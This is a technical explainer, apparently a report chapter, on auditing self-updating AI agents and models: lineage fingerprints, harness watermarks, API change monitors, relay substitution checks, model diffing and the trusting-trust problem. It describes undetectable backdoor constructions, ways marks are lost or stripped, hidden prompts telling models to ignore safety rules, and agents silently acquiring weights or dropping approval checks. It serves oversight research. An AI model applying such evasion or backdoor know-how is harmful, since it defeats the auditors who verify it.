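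The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training order, which most developers keep private. An outside auditor would need the developer to supply it, or at least the part covering some public texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The test also needs many queries, although Kuditipudi and colleagues put the cost for one small commercial model at about $180 in May 2025. The evidence is weaker if the tester has only text generated by the suspect model. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another worked with a few hundred, but in small trials it lost its power to detect copying once the copier had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as were used in the original training.

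### Further training, merging and distillation

A self-updating agent may train its model every night for a year, so it matters how much further training these tests can withstand. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) presents a fingerprint derived from a model's random starting weights and tests it on descendants of Llama 2 that had trained on between 5 million and 500 billion further tokens. It also tests models that continued training on children's stories or on code. The fingerprint identified the right parent in both of these cases, while some rival methods mostly picked up similar subject matter.

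But according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), long further training and heavy pruning, which removes parts of a model, can change the weights enough to weaken fingerprints based on them. The two findings are compatible because a test's reliability depends largely on what it compares. Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between two models' weights as evidence of ancestry, since some related models are further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues got reliable results from the same distance by comparing it with the distances for shuffled copies of one of the models.

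**Merging** combines the weights of several models, so the result has more than one parent. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average. If a developer merges 60% of one model with 40% of another, and a certain weight is 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second, it will be 0.14 in the result. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads about half a million weights of each kind from the same positions in every file and looks for the proportions that fit best:

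$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here $y$ is the sample from the merged model, $x_i$ is the sample from each candidate parent and $\alpha_i$ is that parent's share. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. It is harder to tell whether a merge took place, because adding a second parent to the equation always improves the fit a little. On the tool's scale, an exact merge scores near 1, a merge followed by fine-tuning about 0.4, and a model that isn't a merge about 0.25. The tool reports a merge at 0.30 or above, which leaves little margin for an agent that keeps training after a merge.

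**Distillation** means training a model, called the student, on another model's answers. A student that starts from fresh weights inherits behaviour but no weights, and researchers disagree on whether to call it a descendant. Stemma treats it as one. Zhu and colleagues don't, and neither does *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026). Its weight test gave high scores to fine-tuned, pruned and compressed copies and scores near zero to students. An auditor therefore has to decide which kind of ancestry matters before choosing a test, using a weight test for a licence that covers the weights and a behaviour test for a ban on training from a model's answers.

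Distillation is very hard to detect from the student alone. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that it becomes much easier with an earlier version of the student, $R$, to compare with the present one, $S$. For an answer $y$ that a possible teacher gives to a question $x$, they calculate

$$\text{score} = \ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y)$$

where $\ell$ measures how surprising a model finds the answer. A high score means that the answer has become less surprising since the earlier version. The true teacher's answers should show the largest average fall.

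In controlled trials with 19 students and four candidate teachers, this method picked the right teacher every time. When the researchers used only the student's own surprise, without the earlier version, they picked the right teacher in 29% of cases for one teacher and never for the other two. Applied to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the best match. The trials covered the simple case of one teacher in the last stage of training. The tester also needs access to the models' token probabilities. The method is well suited to a self-updating agent if somebody keeps its old weights, because an auditor with last month's version could check whether the agent has since learned from another company's model.

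Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release, such as by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt. Some of these fingerprints last much better than others. In *DNF* (2026), two rounds of fine-tuning erased a fingerprint called HashChain but left another, Instructional Fingerprinting, fully intact. *KinGuard* (2026) tested a version of Instructional Fingerprinting and found that it was unreliable after fine-tuning and disappeared quickly when models were merged. So a developer can't assume that a fingerprint that survived one kind of training will survive another.

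Some recent marks also pass to students. The mark in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) passed to a student when only 5% of its 1,000 training examples came from the subject area that carried the mark, while five older fingerprints failed in every distillation trial. A watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also passed to a student, but students of an unmarked teacher were falsely flagged slightly more often than the intended 1%. A tester who uses such a mark needs unmarked students as controls.

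### Marks in a copied harness

None of these tests can establish where a harness came from, and a harness is often easier to copy than a set of weights. A packaging error exposed the 512,000 lines of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and within hours people had copied them to public sites. Someone who copies such a harness can run it through a self-update loop and sell the result under another name. Once a file has been changed, its hash will no longer match the original, and the copier has no reason to keep an honest record.

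Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, measured whether an owner's hidden marks survive this process when nobody is trying to remove them. Most of their tests used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent searches rooms for household objects. The harness contained a table of 61 kinds of object and where each usually turns up. When several places were about equally likely, a secret key decided their order. With one key, for example, the agent would look for an apple on the side table, then in the fridge, then on the dining table.

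The order of these near-ties had no measurable effect on the agent's success rate, but the table as a whole raised that rate from 83.6% to 88.2%, so an update loop that deletes the table makes the agent slightly worse. The owner can check for the mark with only an ordinary customer's access, by giving the agent tasks and watching where it looks first. The mark counts as detected if the search order fits the owner's key better than it fits about 99% of 199 other keys. In 1,400 tests on harnesses that had never carried the mark, it was falsely detected once.

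The reading takes at least 40 games. The owner also has to choose the key before releasing the harness, since anyone could search for a matching key afterwards. A dated entry in a transparency log would show that the owner had done so.

Li and colleagues ran marked harnesses through two published update programs, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, with different models as the proposer. They then tested every final copy in which the program had accepted at least one rewrite of the marked file.

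| Update program | Proposer | What the proposer usually did with the table | Copies with the mark detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3.6 | Kept it whole or deleted it | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA | Llama 3.3 70B | Copied it almost word for word | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA | gpt-6-luna | Dropped many rows but kept the order in the rest | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA | gpt-oss-120b | Wrote a note that most rows were unchanged, without copying them | 0 of 6 |
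| ShinkaEvolve | Qwen3.6 | Kept it in small edits, often lost it in full rewrites | 15 of 20 |
| All | | | 62 of 76 |

The six failures with gpt-oss-120b happened because the model shortened its answers with remarks such as "same as original", and GEPA saved those answers as the complete new file, accidentally removing the table. When ShinkaEvolve prompted the same model for small edits instead, the table usually stayed in the file.

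Older marks did worse. KGW, a published text watermark that favours certain words, survived in 0 of 12 copies because GEPA rewrote the whole prompt that contained it. AgentMark, which hides a signal in an agent's choices, survived in 5 of 12. That figure somewhat understates how well AgentMark survives, because GEPA had saved its two files as one file that wouldn't load. When its code was in the main tool file, AgentMark survived in 9 of 12.

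To explain these results, Li and colleagues split the chance that a single proposal costs the owner the mark into three parts:

$$h = r \cdot d \cdot A$$

Here $r$ is the chance that the proposal rewrites the part holding the mark, $d$ is the chance that the rewrite drops the mark, and $A$ is the chance that the program accepts the result. If GEPA alternates between the prompt and the tool file, $r$ is about 0.5. Qwen3.6 deleted the table in 18 of 318 rewrites and broke the file in another 18, so $d$ is about 0.11. If the program accepts 40% of such proposals, then $h = 0.5 \times 0.11 \times 0.4$, or about 0.02. The owner would lose the mark in roughly one proposal in 45.

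Most proposals never reach the final copy, though. What matters for that copy is $J$, the number of accepted rewrites of the marked file among its ancestors. If $q_j$ is the chance that the $j$-th of these rewrites loses the mark, the chance that the mark survives them all is

$$S(J) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} (1 - q_j)$$

If the program accepts rewrites without the mark as readily as rewrites that keep it, $q_j$ is $d$. With Qwen3.6, the mark would then have about a 70% chance ($0.89^3$) of surviving three accepted rewrites and a 31% chance of surviving ten. With gpt-oss-120b under GEPA, $d$ is close to 1, so the first accepted rewrite would almost certainly destroy the mark.

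A program that tests each change thoroughly should do better, because it can detect that the agent got worse without the table. With three games per decision, GEPA let through 29 losses of marked parts, compared with 30.2 expected with no selection. With ten games, losses fell to 14% of the expected number, mainly because rewrites that deleted the table often broke something else too.

The formula explains results better than it predicts them. Li and colleagues wrote down their predictions before 96 further runs, and the predictions for Qwen3.6 were not detectably better than assuming the same survival rate for every run. Most copies had also been through only one or two accepted rewrites of the marked file, far fewer than an agent that updates itself every night would accumulate.

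The mark may not transfer to other kinds of agent either. In a second environment, where the agent helped customers fix their phones, all 38 of GEPA's accepted edits to the tool file changed a marked checklist, and the only mark still detectable was in a copy without such an edit. Nobody has tried the marks on coding agents like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edit their own files with tools. A copier who knows the scheme can also defeat it with no measurable loss.

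The mark usually survived a change of model. When Li and colleagues ran 50 GEPA copies on a different model, they still detected the mark in 47. A positive result therefore identifies the harness but not the model it runs on.

### What a match leaves open

Disputes over undisclosed parent models can be hard to settle with one number. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, the group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer of both models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements. Unrelated pairs typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and known descendants above 0.9. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

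The figure is suspicious, but one correlation doesn't show how often unrelated models of similar design would score as high. The number of comparison models limits what a tester can claim. Thakur and Khoury note that if a suspect scores higher than every one of $n$ unrelated models, the p-value is at most $1/(n+1)$. With seven such models, as in their study of Llama 2, that bound is 1 in 8, which is weak support for a public accusation. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Stemma, advise reading its scores alongside licences and development records, and not using them as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

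Even a conclusive match shows only that the models share a lineage. Most of the weight tests give the same score regardless of the order in which the two models are compared, so the suspect may descend from the supposed parent, the parent from the suspect, or both from a third model. Release dates or a signed lineage can often settle the direction of descent. The problem is worse within one self-updating agent, because Monday's version and Friday's will both match the original model, and the test won't show which came first or how many versions lay between them.

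A match also reveals little about what changed. A weight test would barely register a tiny edit like GPT-6 Astra's, which greatly improved the small model's maths. A match doesn't show who was responsible either. A company may have bought its model from a supplier who hid the source, or its own agent may have downloaded new weights without asking.

A negative result is harder still to interpret, because it can have many causes other than independence. The tester may have used too few prompts or poor controls, or compared bare text with chat formatting. The true parent may not have been among the candidates. The model may have learned from another model's answers without inheriting its weights, or somebody may have disguised it. All six harnesses that gpt-oss-120b rewrote tested negative, although they were real copies.

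A negative result is weaker evidence against descent when the test often misses descendants like the suspect. Suppose an auditor puts the probability of descent at 50% and runs Stemma at the setting that detects 87.8% of related models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. A negative result lowers that probability to about 11%. But if the suspect has gone through a kind of update after which the test detects only 10% of descendants, the same result lowers it only to about 48%. An auditor can estimate this detection rate by first putting a known descendant through similar updates and testing it.

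## Detecting a change and finding out what it was

Ancestry tests rely on whatever survives an update, so a good one still finds a match after a year of further training. Somebody monitoring an agent instead needs a test that reacts to even a small lasting change. A customer can only send queries and compare today's answers with earlier ones, while an operator or auditor may have both versions and can look inside them.

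Customers have good reason to check, because even a provider can miss a change in its own service. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Nobody noticed for weeks, although the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That year, the chatbot Grok also ran with altered system prompts on the social network X three times, because of rogue employees or bad updates.

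### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. As it falls towards zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. At ordinary temperatures, two batches of answers to the same question will differ even if nothing has changed.

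Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the rounding differences described earlier, which shift the scores slightly. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight shift can change the answer.

A *two-sample test* allows for this by estimating how large a difference chance alone would produce. The tester collects $N$ answers before the suspected change and $N$ after it, and calculates some measure of the difference between them. A program then splits all $2N$ answers at random into two groups of $N$ and recalculates the measure, perhaps a thousand times. If nothing has changed, the "before" and "after" labels are arbitrary, so the real split should look like the random ones. If 1% of the random splits show a difference at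 least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

A small p-value is evidence that the answers have changed, but it does not show why. New weights, an edited prompt or a software upgrade could all be responsible. Frequent testing also produces many false alarms. Testing 189 services every hour at the 5% level would mean 4,536 tests a day and about 227 expected false alarms. A permanent monitor therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will make it miss some small changes.

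### Tracking log-probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the answer, in the form of logarithms. These carry far more information than a single word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It averages each token's log-probability over the answers in each group, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$, and then calculates the mean gap over all $n$ tokens:

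$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

To measure the monitor's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 variants of each of five small models. The monitor's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that repeats 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer passages of text. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer passages.

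The monitor could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for every test to detect. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's answers with the next day's, and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes were on open-weight models.

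That last figure partly reflects the choice of endpoints, since most served open-weight models, but a difference remains after allowing for this. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, whose endpoints seem to have served closed models, had 3 changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring. The other providers had 34 in about 31, roughly four times the rate. Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't stop providers from changing what they run.

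No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text. The 37 changes are therefore shifts in output, and some may not involve a new model.

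Comparing adjacent days can miss slow drift, so a customer should also compare each new sample with one from the day they approved the agent. The method also requires the provider to return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned them.

### Watching inputs that are nearly tied

B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking, needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues designed it around *border inputs*, which are prompts where two next tokens are nearly tied. Suppose only two tokens matter, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and a small update changes the gap between their scores by $\delta$. The strength of the evidence in each answer is then roughly

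$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. If one token is the clear favourite, $p(1-p)$ shrinks faster than $T^2$ as the temperature falls, and the change becomes invisible. If the tokens are exactly tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter and the signal grows without limit.

An example at an ordinary temperature shows why the choice of input matters. Suppose an update moves a tied input from 50/50 to 70/30. The usual formula for the number of samples needed from each version is

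$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.7$ and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.6. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The answer is about 93 samples of each version. If the same shift in scores hit an input that had been split 99/1, it might move it only to 97.7/2.3, and the tester would need about 1,500.

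Lowering the temperature makes a change even easier to detect with the tied input. At $T = 0.1$, the shift that produced 70/30 at $T = 1$ would give one token more than 99.9% of the probability, so a few answers would reveal the shift.

B3IT finds border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. A single input is weak evidence, because a perfect tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The chance that all five inputs do this in the same check is about 1 in 1,000. The monitor averages the shift over the five inputs.

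Exact ties between scores are fairly common in practice because of limited numerical precision and noise in serving, although in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

On deliberately altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks for $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one of these cases, a public changelog confirms that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

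After an alarm, the old border inputs may no longer be close to a tie, so the monitor has to find new ones. The initial search and reference samples cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the trial, so repeating them is affordable even for an agent that updates every night.

### When a customer suspects a substitute

To detect that a service has changed, a customer needs only an earlier sample from it. Showing that the service is selling one model and running another also requires a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison.

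For open-weight models, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use a copy on the tester's own machine. The test has four steps:

1. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
2. The tester scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words come.
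3. For each prompt, the tester finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.
4. If the two models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The tester checks whether they bunch together instead.

Because the prompts are ordinary and each is sent only once, a dishonest provider would struggle to recognise the audit and switch to the real model to answer it. The test reliably detected hidden prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was less reliable at detecting copies compressed to 4 bits per weight, and it almost never detected 8-bit copies of two of the three models tested. A provider could save money by using such a copy, and most customers could not prove it.

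Many people reach closed models through relay services, which resell access and may substitute another model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 45.83% failed an identity check. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and they draw no conclusion about the reseller's intent.

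By October 2026 such checks had become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service to make five simple choices, such as picking from a list of numbers or colours, 50 times each. Models have stable favourites even when asked to choose at random, so the tester can compare the pattern of answers with a stored sample from the official service. The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, and the evidence of substitution was clearly stronger for the substitutes than for the real models. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

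A relay can fail an audit even when it serves the right model, if it uses different settings. DeepSeek Flash failed 99–100% of audits when the relay added an instruction such as answering in lowercase or in a set format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change. A failed audit is therefore a reason to ask what the provider changed, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

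A relay might also send only some requests to the substitute. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share, but they have tried this only in simulations. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the pattern of answers to tell a part-time substitute from an honest change in settings. Honest changes mostly shift the whole batch of answers, while a part-time substitute adds individual answers that look odd for the advertised model.

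### How far these tests carry over to agents

All of these tests were designed for a single model. An agent adds a system prompt, tools and memory, and each of them can change the output while the weights stay the same. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added only a system message to five models, without changing the weights, and then ran several identity tests. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly reported as different.

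| Added system message | Test comparing passages of text | Rank-based uniformity test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AgentProv compares the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such situations and 50 tries at each, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When prompts were added, it raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials (7%), compared with 67% for the test on text passages and 53% for the rank-based test. The 7% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 trials.

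This stability is a drawback when the agent updates itself, because a test unaffected by the system prompt will also miss a rewrite of that prompt. A text-based test may detect the rewrite but can't distinguish it from new weights. Running both tests gives a rough diagnosis. If the text has changed but the tool choices haven't, the cause is more likely an edit to the harness than new weights.

Token counts can also help. Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens they sent with the number that providers reported. In one case the provider reported 25 extra, which suggests a hidden prompt.

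Wang and colleagues' test also requires control over the list of tools. A customer has that control with a bare model but usually not with a finished agent, whose harness supplies its own tools.

Memory is harder to deal with. The tests treat each answer as independent, but an agent that remembers 49 identical questions may answer the fiftieth differently. A tester would have to start each run from the same saved memory, which requires the operator's help. Without that help, the agent may behave differently from one week to the next because of what other users asked it to do. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says of monitoring in general that drift can come from retrieval, tools or user feedback as well as from the model.

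An alternative is to test the whole agent and count how often its decisions change. *RADE* (2026) proposes the measure

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If two versions differ on 15 of 500 test requests, $D$ is 3%, and a reviewer can go through those 15. The measure misses any change in what an answer contains when its type stays the same, so a wrong answer that replaces a right one doesn't count.

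Two runs of the same version can also differ by chance. If an agent passes a certain request to a person 10% of the time, two runs will differ on that request 18% of the time. The tester should therefore also run the old version against itself, as a frozen control, and check whether the old and new versions differ more often than the two control runs do.

Testing a whole agent is expensive because each sample is a complete task. Suppose an agent asks permission before 70% of file deletions, and an update lowers that to 50%. Detecting the drop takes about 93 runs of each version, as with the border input. At a dollar a run, testing this one behavior costs $186.

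### Reading the difference in code and in weights

Anyone who has both versions can compare the files. For source code, the usual method is a *diff*, a list of the lines added or removed. It shows every change in the files it covers, and a programmer can read it. If an agent has given itself a new tool, the diff shows the tool.

The length of a diff is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one line can remove the check that requires human approval before the agent runs a command, while renaming a variable in a thousand places doesn't affect what the agent does. Small effects also compound, because the harness runs the same code at every step. If a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it, an edit that raises the error rate per step from 1% to 3% cuts the success rate from 37% to 5%.

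Prompt edits are easy to read, but it is hard to predict their effects, which depend on how the model responds to the new wording. A reviewer who understands an edit may still have to run the agent to find out what it does.

People can't even read a change to a model's weights. Subtracting one weight file from the other gives billions of small, unlabeled numbers. A model spreads each concept over many weights and uses each weight for many concepts, so a single changed number has no meaning by itself, and its effect depends on all the others.

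The size of the difference between two weight files doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed either. Reordering the units within a model's layers can change nearly every position in the file without changing any of the model's answers, while GPT-6 Astra's tiny edit raised a small model's maths score sixfold. Finding out what a weight change did requires running both versions of the model and comparing their answers or internal states.

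### Comparing the answers

The simplest approach is to send both versions the same large set of prompts and have another language model describe how their answers differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a procedure in which this model reads paired answers and lists what distinguishes them. Further steps summarise the lists and group similar items into findings such as "version B gives more warnings". Unlike an ordinary benchmark, this approach can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for.

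A more elaborate approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or style, so a tester can check which ones appear more often in one version's answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of the simple approach did about as well as the autoencoder approach and usually described the differences at a more general level. An auditor with limited time can reasonably start with the simple approach.

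Both approaches depend on prompts that trigger the change. If a change affects only 0.03% of traffic, like the hidden safeguards once planned for Fable 5, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests would miss it about 74% of the time.

### Comparing the internal states

A change in the weights may leave traces inside the model even when the answers look normal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 models that other researchers had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose or that they had fine-tuned themselves. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The method runs 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both versions and records the activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal state, at a middle layer. It then averages the difference at each of the first five tokens:

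$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{new}} - h_j^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the internal state at token $j$. The average difference $\bar\delta_j$ is often related to the fine-tuning, even though the web text is not. One technique translates $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembles. Another magnifies it and adds it to the model's internal state while the model generates text. When the researchers did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it responded to a request for a joke with text about cake. The same method revealed a preference for cats in a model that had acquired it by training only on lists of numbers.

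The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the two versions managed 39%, despite having ten times as many exchanges. The agent with the results got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

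These results don't extend to all fine-tuning. The traces seem to come from training examples that all share one theme. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agent could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. An agent that trained itself only on kelp, the invented query language in Irregular's experiment, would probably leave clear traces, while one that trained each night on a day's varied work might leave hardly any. Someone could also try to hide a narrow change by mixing in other data.

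A *crosscoder* extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It learns one list of features from which it can rebuild the internal states of both. For each feature $i$, it also learns a direction $d_i^A$ in model A and a direction $d_i^B$ in model B. The ratio

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

is close to 1 if the feature matters only in A, close to 0 if it matters only in B, and about 0.5 if the models share it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features, since a shared feature helps to rebuild both models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this by reserving part of the list for each model alone.

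They used the method on models from different companies. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature that controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. The unaltered model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they turned the feature up and answered more truthfully when they turned it down. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which controlled refusals over copyright. Turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

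Jiralerspong and Bricken present this as a way to generate leads that each need checking. Most features that appeared exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. For example, a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama appeared in only four of five runs. In early trials, the method could perform poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, the comparison that matters most for a self-updating agent.

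*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses that case. On narrowly fine-tuned models, its method performed about as well as that of Minder and colleagues and didn't need an agent to question the models. But those models carry unusually strong traces of their training, so the result may not hold for a broader update.

### Changes that no efficient test can find

Better tools can't detect every change. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key. The scope of the proof depends on what access the tester has.

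If the tester can only send queries, the theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The attacker adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers. If the signature is present, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, even if the tester can also query the original. The same construction should work for a language model behind an API, because choosing the next token is a kind of classification.

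A tester who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For this kind of access, the proofs cover only some simple models. The main one uses *random Fourier features*, which means it transforms the input with a set of random numbers and trains only the final layer. If the attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution that looks random to any efficient test, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester with all the weights and training data. The paper gives a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random units.

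Neither result shows that a backdoor can go undetected by someone who inspects the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The results also don't establish what a tester could learn by comparing a suspect model with a trusted parent. In a harness, a signature check would be ordinary code that a reviewer could find in the diff, unless the agent called it on someone else's server.

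The theorems also don't stop an auditor from using a hash to detect that the weights have changed. They limit what anyone can conclude from testing the finished model, so the auditor may need evidence of how it was made. In the Fourier case, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who supplied those numbers and repeated the training could rule out this backdoor.

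## Faults inherited through a correct lineage

Repeating a build rules out a planted fault only if the build tools are sound. Ken Thompson explained this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the example of a *compiler*, a program that turns human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version has to build each new one.

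Thompson first changed the compiler's source so that the compiler would make Unix's login program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new executable. He compiled this version once, installed the executable and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, anyone who used that executable to build the compiler from clean source got another compromised compiler, "with no trace in source anywhere".

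A version record wouldn't reveal this fault. Each compiler did come from the listed source and parent, so every hash, signature and parent link would be correct.

### Checking one compiler with another

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), which developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. *Diverse double-compiling* uses a second compiler as a check on the first:

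1. The checker takes the source of the suspect compiler's parent, $s_P$, and builds it with a trusted compiler, $c_T$.
2. The checker uses the result to build the suspect compiler's own source, $s_A$.
3. The checker compares the new executable with the suspect one, $c_A$, bit for bit.

If $c(s, x)$ is the executable that compiler $x$ makes from source $s$, the test is whether

$$c_A = c(s_A, c(s_P, c_T))$$

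Two compilers normally turn the same source into different machine code, so the first step won't reproduce the parent's file. But the program it produces should behave like the parent, because both come from the same source. Given $s_A$, the two should produce identical output. If the suspect executable contains something that the sources don't, the comparison fails unless the trusted compiler inserts exactly the same thing. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers, and the checker can choose the second one after the attack.

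Wheeler recommends first repeating the original build with the original tools, as a control. He found that this often fails because organisations haven't recorded everything that went into the build. Even careful records can be wrong. When he tested GCC, a widely used compiler, the executables didn't match at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it as documented. Once he corrected the build, the executables were identical.

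A match shows that the source and the executable correspond, but the source may be malicious. On his web page of the same title, Wheeler describes the gain as being able to review source code instead of machine code. Reviewing only the newest source isn't enough, because an attacker can put a self-copying fault into version 2's source and remove it from version 3's. If version 2's executable builds version 3, the fault carries over into version 3's executable. Wheeler advises checking every executable before anyone uses it as a compiler, and working through a line of ancestors from oldest to newest.

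### When the builder is an agent

In a self-update loop, the parent agent takes the compiler's place, reading the results of some tasks and writing the child agent. Wheeler's method needs a parent compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which an agent usually doesn't. Two untampered runs that start from the same parent and the same failures may produce different tools, so an exact comparison would nearly always fail.

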